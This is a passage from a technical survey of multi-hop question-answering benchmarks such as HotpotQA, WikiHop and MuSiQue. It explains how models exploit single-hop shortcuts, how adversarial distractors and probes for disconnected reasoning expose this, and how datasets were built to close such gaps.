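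The templates also keep questions from copying the wording of the evidence. Ho and colleagues looked for shortcuts in 2023 and found that word matching was common in a small subset of HotpotQA but not in 2WikiMultihopQA.

Questions generated from templates are repetitive. On average, each compositional template produced about 109 questions and each bridge-comparison template about 650. All the compositional questions use just 13 relations for the first hop and 22 for the second. A system can therefore learn to handle a particular template without learning to understand unfamiliar questions. Similarly, a network trained on thousands of inference questions may memorize their 28 patterns.

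The answers are repetitive too. "Yes" and "no" make up 31.2% of them, and dates another 16.9%. The program paired entities at random, and two random people rarely come from the same country, so most of the yes/no answers were originally "no". Ho and colleagues balanced them afterwards so that a system couldn't do well by always answering "no".

The 2023 study found that supporting facts in 2WikiMultihopQA tended to be in the first sentence of a paragraph, more so than in HotpotQA. To test whether a model relied on this, the researchers added unrelated sentences or harmless remarks, such as "a nice film", to each paragraph. In one comparison, a model trained only to answer questions lost 13.4% EM, while a model also trained on supporting facts and triples lost 8.9%. The added sentences don't change the answers, so at least some of the original scores depended on the position of the supporting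 facts.

### WikiHop

An earlier dataset, WikiHop, also used Wikidata (Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2017, *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*). Each question is a triple with the object left blank, as in (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, ?), rather than an ordinary question. In this example, the system has to choose the object from a list that includes India, Iran, Pakistan and Somalia.

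The article on the gardens places them in Mumbai but doesn't name the country, because Welbl and colleagues removed items where an article stated the answer. Their program followed hyperlinks from this article through chains of up to three documents until it reached the correct answer or another entity of the same type. The article on Mumbai leads to India, the correct answer, while the article on the Arabian Sea, which the gardens overlook, mentions Iran, Pakistan and Somalia. The program kept the documents from both the correct and incorrect chains, so WikiHop includes distractors because they lead to plausible wrong answers, whereas 2WikiMultihopQA includes them because they resemble the question.

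This method produced strong associations between documents and answers. If the article on London was among the documents, for example, the answer was likely to be the United Kingdom whatever the question. A program that used only such associations chose the right answer 74.6% of the time. Welbl and colleagues removed items with frequent associations, limited how often any answer could occur and left out articles about the United States, which was the answer to most questions about countries. The training set shrank from about 528,000 items to about 44,000, and the program's accuracy fell to 36.7%. Even then, choosing the most common answer for each relation, without using any documents, was right 38.8% of the time. The final dataset has 51,318 items and uses 277 relations, many more relations than 2WikiMultihopQA uses for its compositional questions.

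WikiHop's program checked only that the documents in a chain were linked and that the last one mentioned the answer, whereas Ho and colleagues' program checked that each step matched a known fact. In a sample of 100 WikiHop development items, the documents did not support the answer in 12 cases, and Wikidata conflicted with Wikipedia in another 8. The researchers also showed crowdworkers the chains that led to correct answers. Of the answers the workers considered at least likely from the text, they judged that 44.1% needed only one document. One item asks for Witold Cichy's citizenship. The program's chain goes from his birthplace to an article that places the town in southern Poland, but the first document already describes him as "a Polish footballer".

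## How two-step questions get answered in one step

A question that describes two steps can sometimes be answered in one. In 2019, three research groups examined how often this happens in HotpotQA. Two built single-hop models, which can't combine passages, and the third added paragraphs that would mislead a system relying on a shortcut. The systems they tested are long out of date, but researchers still use the same questions and distractors.

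### One sentence at a time

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a network that compares the question with each sentence of the evidence separately and picks the highest-scoring sentence. They counted a choice as correct if the sentence contained the answer. A stronger version used BiDAF's method of comparing words.

| Method | WikiHop | HotpotQA | SQuAD |
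|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence | 6.5% | 5.4% | 22.1% |
| Simple network | 60.9% | 45.4% | 70.0% |
| Network based on BiDAF | 66.1% | 57.2% | 88.0% |

One HotpotQA question asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. A system is meant to identify the company as the Oberoi Group, then find that the group's head office is in Delhi. But the sentence with the answer describes the group as "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", which matches the question so closely that a system can skip the first step.

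The 57.2% is higher than the share of questions the network could answer, because finding the right sentence is easier than finding the answer in it. Chen and Durrett note that some sentences contain several plausible answers, and that a reader needs other text to choose between them.

### Why a list of answers makes it worse

WikiHop supplies a list of possible answers with each question. Chen and Durrett trained a network on only the questions and these lists, without any documents, and it chose the right answer 59.7% of the time. One published system that read the documents scored 56.0%, and the best in their comparison scored 64.8%. Always choosing the most common answer for each relation scored only 38.8%. The network may have done far better than this by picking out candidates of the right type. For a question about the employer of a person called Navarro, the list contains only one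 organisation that could employ anyone, the National Autonomous University of Mexico.

To test whether the lists of answer choices were the cause, the researchers turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by mixing each answer with nine names drawn at random from the documents. A network given no documents got 68.0% right. Two networks given the documents got 70.0% and 68.8%, so the documents improved accuracy by at most two percentage points.

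Given a list of possible answers, a system chooses from ten options instead of all the phrases in ten paragraphs, and it can rule out many of the options by type alone. The list also affects what a network learns, because the network can answer most of the training questions by matching them with the options. When tested with the lists, the BiDAF-style network scored 76.0% if it had been trained to mark spans in the text, six points more than if it had been trained on the lists. On WikiHop, however, training on spans brought no improvement.

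Random names make poor wrong answers, as Chen and Durrett acknowledge, so a carefully written list would be harder. Adding more random names lowered all the scores, but the network without documents still scored close to the other two.

### One paragraph at a time

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, by Sewon Min, Eric Wallace and colleagues, tests whether a single-hop model can produce the answer itself. The researchers trained BERT to read the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, the model outputs an answer and a score for how likely it is that the paragraph contains no answer. The final answer comes from the paragraph with the lowest such score.

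This model reached 67.1 F1 on HotpotQA's development set in the distractor setting. The best leaderboard entry in early March 2019 scored 69.8 F1 on the test set.

People also do nearly as well without one of the two gold paragraphs. Min, Wallace and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students in natural language processing. One group saw all ten paragraphs and scored 87.4 F1. Another group saw all but the gold paragraph that didn't contain the answer and scored 82.1.

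In one of the paper's examples, the question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was set up to protect. One gold paragraph identifies the animal as the bonobo, and the other gives its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". The distractors describe other reserves, parks and islands, mostly French-speaking ones, because the program that chose them looked for words shared with the question. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader looking for an animal's former name will find it there without knowing which animal the reserve protects.

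The researchers tested how well a model could do by guessing from the type of answer. They cut each question down to five words, starting with the question word, so the question about the bonobo becomes "What is the former name". The model's F1 score fell from 67.1 to 52.1, so it kept more than three quarters of its score without most of the details that are supposed to identify the answer.

### Four kinds of bridge question

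Min, Wallace and colleagues also read 100 bridge questions together with their ten paragraphs and sorted them by what a reader needs.

| Category | Why one step is or isn't enough | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | Several paragraphs offer an answer of the right type, so the reader needs both facts | 27% |
| Weak distractors | Only one paragraph offers an answer of the right type | 35% |
| Redundant evidence | Part of the question is enough to identify the answer | 26% |
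| Single-hop | The question describes only one step | 8% |
| Excluded | The answer key is wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

Finding the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor is a multi-hop question. The distractors mention several other universities, so a reader has to find out which one employed him. The question about the bonobo shows the effect of weak distractors. The question of which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures contains redundant evidence. The company had only one founder, so a reader can ignore the rest of the description.

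These shares apply only to bridge questions and should not be quoted for HotpotQA as a whole. For comparison questions, the researchers used automatic rules and tested the single-hop model on each group:

| Comparison question | Example | Share | Single-hop model, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs | Was Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively born first? | 45% | 54.5 |
| May need both | Are *Hot Rod* and *The Memory of Our People* both magazines? | 36% | 56.2 |
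| Needs one | Was Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers from England? | 17% | 70.5 |

In the middle group, whether the reader needs the second step depends on the facts. If the first title is not a magazine, the answer is "no" and the reader can stop. The model did little better than chance on the first two groups, because most of these questions have only two possible answers.

Comparison questions make up about 21% of the development set. Weighting the two tables by this share suggests that 31 to 38% of all questions need two paragraphs in the distractor setting, depending on how many in the middle group do. The estimate is rough because it relies on a sample of only 100 bridge questions.

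### Why the dataset's builders found so few

Yang and colleagues had labelled only 6% of their sample of development and test questions as single-hop, but they were classifying the reasoning needed to get from a question's gold paragraphs to its answer. By that standard, the bonobo question has two steps. Min, Wallace and colleagues instead asked whether someone given the actual ten paragraphs could skip a step. For the 35% of bridge questions with weak distractors, different distractors could make both steps necessary.

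Distractors can't explain the whole difference, because a reader can answer the 26% of questions with redundant evidence in one step, whatever the other paragraphs contain. The two groups of researchers seem to have disagreed about what it means for a question to need a fact. Yang and colleagues counted as multi-hop any question that gives two properties of the answer, even though one property may be enough to find it.

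The two groups roughly agree on the share of questions that describe only one step. Yang and colleagues' sample of 100 included six of these single-hop questions and 27 comparison questions. If none of the six was a comparison question, they made up about 8% of the other 73, the same share that Min, Wallace and colleagues found.

### Choosing harder distractors

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, point out that the workers who wrote HotpotQA's questions never saw the distractors, so they could not know whether a question would still need both gold paragraphs once eight distractors were added. An obvious remedy is to keep the questions and find better distractors.

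Min, Wallace and colleagues used their single-hop model to select new distractors. For each question, they retrieved 50 Wikipedia paragraphs by shared words, as Yang and colleagues had done, and kept the eight that the model rated most likely to contain the answer. Fewer than 10% of these were among the original distractors. In a stricter version, the paragraphs also had to be about the same type of entity as the gold paragraphs. The table gives F1 scores.

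| Distractors in the test | Model trained with original distractors | Model retrained with chosen distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.1 | 59.1 |
| Chosen by the model | 46.8 | 60.1 |
| Chosen by the model, matching type | 40.7 | 58.4 |

The new distractors lowered the model's score by 20 points, but retraining restored 13 of them. The retrained model still read each paragraph separately, so it can't have learned to combine facts and must have used other one-step patterns in the new paragraphs. The researchers concluded that nobody yet knew how to find a small set of distractors that makes two steps necessary. Their model did much worse when it had to search all of Wikipedia, mainly because the search often missed the gold paragraphs.

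### Writing paragraphs that mislead

Researchers can also write their own distractors. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added to each SQuAD paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. Bowman (2021) reports in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that these sentences didn't fool people, but the best system Jia and Liang tested fell from 81 to 39 F1.

Jiang and Bansal adapted the idea to HotpotQA. They had found a shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions, usually a few words that led straight to the answer. One question depends on two facts: the singer Sachin Warrier once worked for Tata Consultancy Services, and this company has its headquarters in Mumbai. No distractor mentions a headquarters, so a system can look for that word and ignore Warrier. The researchers closed the shortcut in three steps:

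1. They copied the gold paragraph that contains the answer.
2. They replaced the answer with a similar one, "Delhi" instead of "Mumbai".
3. They replaced the company's name with the title of an unrelated article, "Valencia Street Circuit".

The copy describes an Indian technology company called Valencia Street Circuit with headquarters in Delhi. The answer is still "Mumbai" for anyone who knows where Warrier worked, but a reader who looks only for a headquarters will find two cities. Because a model might learn to ignore paragraphs whose titles appear nowhere else, the researchers also added a real paragraph that mentions each borrowed title. In the 50 altered items they checked, no new paragraph contradicted the right answer.

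They tested HotpotQA's baseline network and their own network, which attends to a different part of the question at each of two steps. The table shows exact match scores.

| Network | Original test | Misleading paragraphs added | Misleading paragraphs added, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| Baseline, also trained on supporting facts | 43.1 | 34.0 | 44.7 |
| Two-step network | 47.7 | 34.7 | 40.7 |
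| Two-step network, also trained on supporting facts | 46.4 | 32.3 | 46.9 |

When a baseline's answer changed from right to wrong, the new answer included words from an added paragraph in 96% of cases, which is good evidence that the baseline had relied on the shortcut. Retraining helped here too, but the improvement is harder to interpret than with the single-paragraph BERT. Because these networks read all the paragraphs together, they may have learned to connect facts or merely to recognise doctored paragraphs. The baseline's score fell much less when it had also trained on supporting facts, perhaps because it then had to find the evidence for the first step as well.

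Adding misleading paragraphs can't make some questions require two steps. One question asks who produced the first film Jennifer Kent directed, and a single sentence about *The Babadook* identifies it as her debut and names its producers. A misleading paragraph would have to contradict that sentence to make another answer plausible.

Jiang and Bansal advise question writers to keep the last step vague. They praise a question about the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in a film, because "government position" gives a system little to search for. But Min, Wallace and colleagues cite the same question as an example of weak distractors, because only one actress in its ten paragraphs held such a position. Careful wording therefore doesn't prevent one-step answers if the distractors are weak.

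Stronger systems soon had the same problem. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering*, altered one step of each question and added a false sentence based on the altered step to every paragraph. For a question about the island 808 nautical miles northwest of Hawaii's capital, the false sentence places an "island of Guangzhou" 808 "l/s" southwest of the capital. The sentence is close to nonsense, but the system changed its answer from Laysan to Guangzhou. Across the development set, the F1 score of SAE, the strongest system the researchers could obtain, fell from 80.7 to 54.1.

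### Large language models and plausible distractors

*GRASP* (2026) describes HotpotQA as "increasingly viewed as a near-solved dataset" and cites the 2019 findings as one reason to doubt the dataset's value. Large language models are much better at reading comprehension than the networks in those experiments, and they make different mistakes.

In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) gave Jiang and Bansal's misleading paragraphs to three open models of the time, and the models' scores did not fall. Llama-2-70B's F1 score rose from 53.9 to 54.6. The researchers suspected that the paragraphs were too easy to dismiss because nothing connected them to the rest of the evidence.

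The researchers therefore built complete false chains. One question asks how many people fit into the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs ice hockey team played its home games. The researchers changed "home" to "playoff" and had GPT-4 write two paragraphs to match. In the first, the team plays its playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and in the second, that arena has 4,500 seats. Neither contradicts the true paragraphs, and people in a user study had no trouble finding the right answers. GPT-3.5 fell from 77.2 to 52.7 F1 and Llama-2-70B from 67.7 to 53.2. GPT-4 lost 14 points with two false chains added.

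A model that answers "4,500" may have overlooked one word in the question and then linked two paragraphs correctly, rather than taken a shortcut of the kind found in 2019. Consistent with this, the three open models' scores fell more when the false paragraphs formed a chain than when they were unrelated, though GPT-3.5's did not.

Newer models still make such mistakes, but how often depends greatly on the distractors. Two studies from 2026 tested Google's 2025 model Gemini-2.5-Pro on questions from MuSiQue, the later multi-hop dataset. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) first replaced the facts in the evidence with invented ones, so that a model couldn't answer from memory, and then added false chains that branched off at each step and offered answers of the right type. The chains lowered Gemini's exact match score by 3.1 points and that of the small open model Qwen2.5-7B by 5.5. In *Lost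 in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), distractors written by a language model cut Gemini's score from 87.3 to 37.4. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 80.0 to 67.2, and gpt-oss-120b's from 85.0 to 64.3.

The studies differ in their scoring and instructions, but the distractors may account for much of the gap between 3 and 50 points. Yun and colleagues changed the relation in each false step, so their added paragraphs mostly answer a different question. Lee and colleagues had a model write distractors for the question itself and removed those that might help to answer it. If some of the remaining distractors contradicted the evidence, the tested model had to choose between conflicting texts, which is a different task from following a chain.

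*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests off-target and false passages separately, though only with one-step questions. One type of question asks for a state's minimum wage on a given date. The off-target passage correctly gives the wage for another year, while the false passage gives that same figure for the year in question. Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered 959 multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often a model switched to the misleading answer when given a passage, counting only questions it had answered correctly without one.

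| Passages supplied | Off-target passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Misleading and correct passage | 0.9% | 21.0% |

HotpotQA's distractors are ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs about other things, so they resemble the off-target passages, and the gold paragraphs are always present. If the result carries over to two-step questions, the original distractors should rarely mislead models of this size or larger. When asked directly, the models recognised only 62.4% of off-target passages. Even when they recognised one, they chose the misleading answer 20.3% of the time if they had no other passage. Telling them to use only applicable passages roughly halved these errors, but mainly because they declined to answer much more often.

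Otherwise harmless distractors can lower accuracy in very long inputs. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) hid the evidence for questions from HotpotQA, TriviaQA and two other datasets in about 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of other text. They varied how much of this text came from Wikipedia passages that were on the same topic but didn't contain the answer. The rest was random passages or filler such as "The grass is green". Accuracy fell steeply as the share of same-topic passages rose from 0 to 10%, and only slightly after that.

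The researchers explain this by attention, the weights that determine how much each token contributes to a model's output. In the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that retrieve information, a token from an on-topic passage received about 340 times the weight of a token of filler. The share of the distractors' total weight that goes to on-topic passages is therefore

340p / (340p + 1 − p)

For p = 0.1, this is 34 / 34.9, or about 97%. Adding more on-topic passages or removing half of them hardly changes it. A search engine is likely to return this kind of passage. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) reports that irrelevant passages are more likely to mislead a model the higher a search engine ranks them.

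### Taking a shortcut and needing one

A system that takes a shortcut may still be able to answer without it. The graduate students who scored 82.1 F1 with a paragraph missing could surely have followed both steps if they had seen all the evidence. The single-paragraph BERT could not combine facts across paragraphs, so its 67.1 F1 is evidence of how well the questions can be answered without doing so. Another system with the same score may have followed the full chain, or it may have used disconnected reasoning, which draws on several parts of the evidence without using one fact to select another.

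Misleading paragraphs provide more direct evidence, because a system misled by them must have relied on something other than the full chain of reasoning. Bowman warns that one way to overstate such results is to treat an old failure as a fact about current systems. The best system of 2017 scored 39 F1 on Jia and Liang's altered SQuAD. Within two years BERT reached 64 and XLNet 69, but researchers continued to cite the original result as evidence of a weakness in neural networks in general. The same caution applies to the 2019 numbers above and to the 2026 studies, which did not test the strongest models of late 2026.

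The other mistake is to measure ability with a test built from one model's failures. HotpotQA's own filter raises the same problem. Bowman considers absolute scores on such tests meaningless as measures of ability. The drop to 46.8 F1 is open to this objection because the single-hop model's own scores determined the distractors. Jiang and Bansal's paragraphs are less open to it, because the two wrote them without consulting any model.

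A steady score doesn't prove ability either. Bhuiya and colleagues point out that a model may pass a test of this kind because the test targets the wrong weakness. Llama-2-13B scored slightly higher with Jiang and Bansal's paragraphs than without them, but its F1 score fell by 12 points with the false chains.

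## Measuring whether a system combines facts

Single-hop models can score well on HotpotQA without combining passages, but their results don't measure how much of another system's score comes from shortcuts. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) designed a test for disconnected reasoning that works on any model.

### Removing one fact at a time

In their example, the question is which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. One fact in the evidence is that the Cold War began in 1947, and another is that India became independent in 1947. A reader who combines these facts uses the year to identify India. But no other fact in the evidence gives a date for a country's independence, so a system can return "India" without knowing when the Cold War began. It can even find both supporting facts by looking separately for something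 about the Cold War and something about independence.

The test, which Trivedi and colleagues call a probe, has four steps:

1. Remove the Cold War fact. Record the system's answer, its confidence and the supporting facts it selects.
2. Put that fact back, remove the one about India, and record the same things.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers, and pool the two sets of supporting facts.
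4. Compare the results with the key.

Suppose the system answers "India" with a confidence of 0.8 when the Cold War fact is missing, and "Korea" with 0.3 when the India fact is missing. The probe keeps "India", which is correct. The system never received both facts together, so it can't have used one to select the other.

In general, let C be the evidence and F the set of supporting facts, and split F into two non-empty parts, F₁ and F₂. Write C \ F₁ for the evidence without F₁. A system shows disconnected reasoning on a question Q if, for at least one such split,

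the more confident of answer(Q, C \ F₁) and answer(Q, C \ F₂) is correct

The condition for supporting facts is

support(Q, C \ F₁) ∪ support(Q, C \ F₂) = F

A set of n facts can be split into two groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which gives one split for two facts and seven for a four-hop question. The researchers take the lower of the system's F1 on the original question and its F1 on the probe as the score it can get without combining facts. They attribute the rest of the original score to combining facts.

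The researchers ran the probe on HotpotQA, treating each gold paragraph as one fact. XLNet's answers scored 71.9 F1, but by the probe's estimate only about 17.5 of those points came from combining facts. The estimate was roughly the same for HotpotQA's much simpler baseline network. On a joint measure of answers and supporting paragraphs, XLNet beat the baseline by 14 points, but only 3 of those points came from combining facts. As a check, the researchers probed a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. It scored almost the same on the probe as on the original questions, which is the expected result for a model that can't combine paragraphs.

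The researchers then trained XLNet on the probe's incomplete evidence to see how well a model could do with disconnected reasoning. The model scored 91.2 F1 at finding the supporting paragraphs and 75.7 at finding the supporting sentences, without seeing both gold paragraphs together. HotpotQA asks for supporting facts so that systems show their evidence, but a system can evidently collect that evidence piece by piece.

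XLNet could have earned the other 54 or so points of its answer score without combining facts, but it may still have combined them when it had both paragraphs. The same problem would arise if the probe were used on people. The graduate students tested by Min, Wallace and colleagues did nearly as well on bridge questions when one gold paragraph was missing, so a similar calculation might give them a very low score for combining facts.

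Trivedi and colleagues also point out that the probe is unfair to a model that has already learned one of the facts. If a model has memorized that the Cold War began in 1947, it can connect this date with the paragraph on India even after the researchers delete the Cold War paragraph. The probe counts the answer as disconnected reasoning, although the model used one fact to select another. Current language models have memorized far more of Wikipedia than XLNet had, so the probe would probably overstate their use of shortcuts.

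### Noticing that a fact is missing

A system that doesn't connect facts is unlikely to detect that one of them is missing. Without the Cold War paragraph, it will still choose India, and it may select a war that began in 1950 as its other supporting fact. A reader who connects the facts would notice that 1950 doesn't match 1947 and that the evidence no longer answers the question.

Trivedi and colleagues built a sufficiency test on this difference. Each question comes with three versions of the evidence:

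| Evidence | Correct response |
|---|---|
| One irrelevant paragraph removed | The evidence is sufficient, and here is the answer |
| First gold paragraph removed | The evidence is insufficient |
| Second gold paragraph removed | The evidence is insufficient |

They remove an irrelevant paragraph from the first version so that a system can't use the amount of text as a clue. One wrong judgement about sufficiency gives a score of zero for the whole group, so a system that always responds "sufficient" scores zero. If all three judgements are right, the system gets the usual score for its answer.

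The highest answer score that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning fell from 59.8 to 40.7 F1. When the score also covered supporting sentences, disconnected reasoning could still earn 36 points under the sufficiency test, compared with 47 under Jiang and Bansal's misleading paragraphs and 33 under both methods together. Shortcuts can still earn many points because a system can check for each fact separately. For example, it can look for any mention of the Cold War and any mention of independence, and respond "insufficient" if either is missing.

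The test also works only if every gold paragraph is necessary. A reader can answer the HotpotQA question about the band Malfunkshun from the paragraph on *Return to Olympus* alone. With the other paragraph removed, the response scored as correct is "insufficient", so a careful reader who finds the answer gets zero. Redundant evidence is common in HotpotQA's bridge questions, so this problem could affect many items.

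### Building multi-hop questions from single-hop ones

The same researchers went on to build a dataset in which each step should depend on the one before. *MuSiQue* explains the aim with a simple calculation. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It will then complete all k steps with probability pᵏ. It could instead ignore the earlier steps and guess the last one from the question's wording, which works with probability r. This table uses p = 0.9 and r = 0.7:

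| Steps | Following every step | Guessing the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

With four steps, the guess is more likely to be right than working through every step. Longer chains therefore favor the shortcut unless the dataset's builders also lower r to less than pᵏ.

MuSiQue took single-hop questions from SQuAD and four other datasets and paired questions where the answer to one appears in the other. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" has the answer Hifikepunye Pohamba. Crowdworkers merged such pairs into questions like "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" and also wrote longer questions with up to four steps.

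Before merging a pair, the researchers hid the linking name and gave a model the second question with its gold paragraph and nine distractors. If the model could still tell who succeeded the unnamed person, the second step didn't depend on the first, and they rejected the pair. Let qᵢ be the question at step i, aᵢ its answer and C the evidence. For a model M, the full condition is

M(qᵢ with aⱼ hidden, C) ≠ aᵢ, for every step i that uses the answer to step j

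M(qᵢ, no evidence) ≠ aᵢ, for every step i

The second line excludes steps that the model can answer from memory. In practice, the researchers applied it only to the first question in each pair, and they used limits on F1 instead of requiring a completely wrong answer. The masking filter kept 26.5% of the candidate second questions. When they repeated it on the finished validation set with newly trained models, 79.0% of the final steps passed, so about a fifth still had a shortcut that a model could learn.

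The main version of MuSiQue has 24,814 questions with 20 paragraphs each. Its training and test questions share no single-hop questions, answers or gold paragraphs. A model given only one paragraph scored 32.0 F1 on this dataset. It scored 85.1 with an ordinary random split, and 59.2 when only the masking filter was left out.

A fuller version pairs every question with an unanswerable version. To make it, the researchers choose one step and make sure that none of the 20 paragraphs contains its answer. They remove even unmarked paragraphs that contain it, so redundant evidence is less of a problem than in the HotpotQA version of the sufficiency test. One of the researchers checked 50 items and agreed with 45 of the labels.

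*MuSiQue* also compares the dataset with its predecessors, using 20,000 training questions from each and the same group of crowdworkers for the human scores. All figures are F1 scores.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, answers | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model given one paragraph, answers | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Disconnected reasoning, answers | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
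| Disconnected reasoning, supporting paragraphs | 93.0 | 98.5 | 63.4 |

The most surprising figure is the 98.5 for 2WikiMultihopQA, which shows that a model can find the gold paragraphs almost perfectly without connecting them. The dataset's builders had checked that neither gold paragraph of a compositional question contained the whole chain. The best model in the comparison had an answer score of 79.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA, close to the human score, while a different model had the best answer score on MuSiQue, only 49.8.

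Models that rely on shortcuts score low on MuSiQue partly because the researchers filtered its questions with models similar to those they later tested. But the filter removed questions with a particular shortcut, whereas HotpotQA's filter removed questions that were easy for one network. The twins lowered the test-set score of a model restricted to one paragraph from 35.7 to 2.3, and that of the best unrestricted model from 52.3 to 34.8.

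One system's scores fit the calculation above well. It split each question into steps and answered them in turn, scoring 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop. A system with a 76% chance of getting each step right would score about 58, 44 and 33. Another system, which read everything at once, scored around 42 whatever the number of steps. A system that often guessed the last step would produce the same flat pattern, although the researchers didn't test this explanation.

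### Clues left by editing the evidence

A sufficiency test needs incomplete evidence, so its designers have to delete or change text. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *ChainCheck* that a system can detect these changes instead of the gap in the reasoning.

Deleting a paragraph leaves an obvious clue, because the remaining text has less in common with the question. On MuSiQue, a classifier that used only features such as shared words and length could tell complete evidence from evidence with a step removed in about 92% of pairs. Han and colleagues therefore changed the linking name instead. Applied to the question about Namibia, with Nelson Mandela as the replacement, their method would produce these versions:

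| Version | First president, in one passage | Pohamba's predecessor, in the other | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sam Nujoma | Sam Nujoma | Intact |
| B | Nelson Mandela | Nelson Mandela | Intact, but edited |
| D | Sam Nujoma | Nelson Mandela | Broken |

Shared words are now almost useless as a clue, and the simple classifier's figure drops to 57%, where chance is 50%. But a language model may assign a low probability to the statement that Pohamba succeeded Nelson Mandela, even without the other passage. Han and colleagues used a language model to rate how probable each passage was on its own, for 2,214 HotpotQA questions. It rated version A as more probable than version D 99.7% of the time. The eleven systems they evaluated ranged from 73.2% to 99.8%, so even a near-perfect result on this comparison is not evidence that a system followed the chain.

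Version B helps to separate the two explanations. If P(X > Y) is the share of questions for which a system rates X as more complete than Y, counting ties as half, then

chain effect = P(B > D) − 0.5

edit effect = P(A > B) − 0.5

An ideal reader would have a chain effect of 0.5 and an edit effect of zero. Two systems illustrate the difference. Their results come from the full set of 2,276 HotpotQA questions to which the 2,214 above belong:

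| System | P(A > D) | Chain effect | Edit effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on one layer of Qwen3.8-27B | 0.995 | 0.192 | 0.432 |
| Gemma-4-31B, with no training on the task | 0.859 | 0.322 | 0.046 |

The trained classifier looks much better on the ordinary comparison, but it responds more to the editing than to the broken chain. Part of this imbalance arises because B has two edited passages and D has one. When the researchers edited both passages in the broken version too, the classifier's chain effect rose to about 0.41, nearly as large as its edit effect.

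A stricter version of the experiment uses two replacement names, so that each edited passage appears equally often in intact and broken chains. A system that rates each passage separately then scores exactly zero. All eleven systems scored between 0.308 and 0.484 out of a possible 0.5, but a program that only checked whether the names in the two passages matched scored the full 0.5. The systems therefore detect when a link is missing, but the experiment can't show that they understand what the link means. The name-matching program would give the same result if the second passage said only that Pohamba had once met Nujoma.

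### Explanations that don't match the answer

Supporting facts help a user check a system's answer only if the answer came from those facts. In *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) examined HotpotQA's baseline and an improved version of it. The systems sometimes took an answer from a sentence they hadn't selected, and sometimes selected sentences unrelated to their answer.

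Schuff and colleagues proposed two scores for this mismatch, neither of which needs an answer key. If a system gives A answers, of which I lie inside its selected sentences and O lie in other sentences, its answer-location score is

I / (A + O)

The improved baseline had 67.5% of its answers inside the selected sentences and 11.6% outside. The rest were neither, for example because they came from article titles. The baseline's score was 0.675 / 1.116, or about 0.60.

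The fact-removal score measures whether answers change when the researchers delete sentences:

share changed by deleting selected sentences / (1 + share changed by deleting other sentences)

Deleting up to four of the sentences that the improved baseline selected as evidence changed 77.1% of its answers, and deleting up to four others changed 16.4%, for a score of about 0.66. Nearly a quarter of the answers stayed the same without most or all of the stated evidence. But a changed answer doesn't prove multi-hop reasoning, since deleting the one sentence that contains the answer will usually change it.

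The researchers also asked 40 people to judge whether a system's answers to 25 questions were correct. Each person saw the answers and explanations of one system, or the official ones. People were least accurate when judging the improved baseline, although it had the highest joint F1 of the three systems, at 52.5. They were most accurate with the system that had the lowest joint F1, at 49.7, which Schuff and colleagues had trained to match its answers to its explanations. With only three systems, an exact reversal like this would happen by chance one time in six. The study shows that a system with a higher joint F1 can have less useful explanations, but not that this is common.

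### Asking about each step

Another way to test whether a system followed a chain is to ask it about each step. *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...* (Tang, Ng and Tung, 2020) splits 1,000 HotpotQA bridge questions into two sub-questions each. A program proposed the splits, and a person corrected them and dropped any question that didn't seem to need two steps.

A system was asked when Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. It correctly answered 1999, but when asked to name the film, it chose *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It also gave the correct year for the *End of Days* promo, probably because it could find the date from the band's name alone.

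The researchers tested three of the best systems of the time, DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA. The systems got at least one sub-question wrong for 49.8 to 60.4% of the full questions they answered correctly. These figures use exact match, which counts "City of Angles" as wrong if the answer key has "City of Angles (film)". With a more lenient rule, the range is about 38 to 49%.

Some of these failures may mean only that the systems, trained on long questions, handled short ones badly. The pattern across the two steps is more revealing. The published counts give the following chances of answering the full question correctly:

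| Sub-questions answered correctly | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 82% | 91% | 88% |
| Only the second | 84% | 85% | 75% |
| Only the first | 36% | 28% | 20% |
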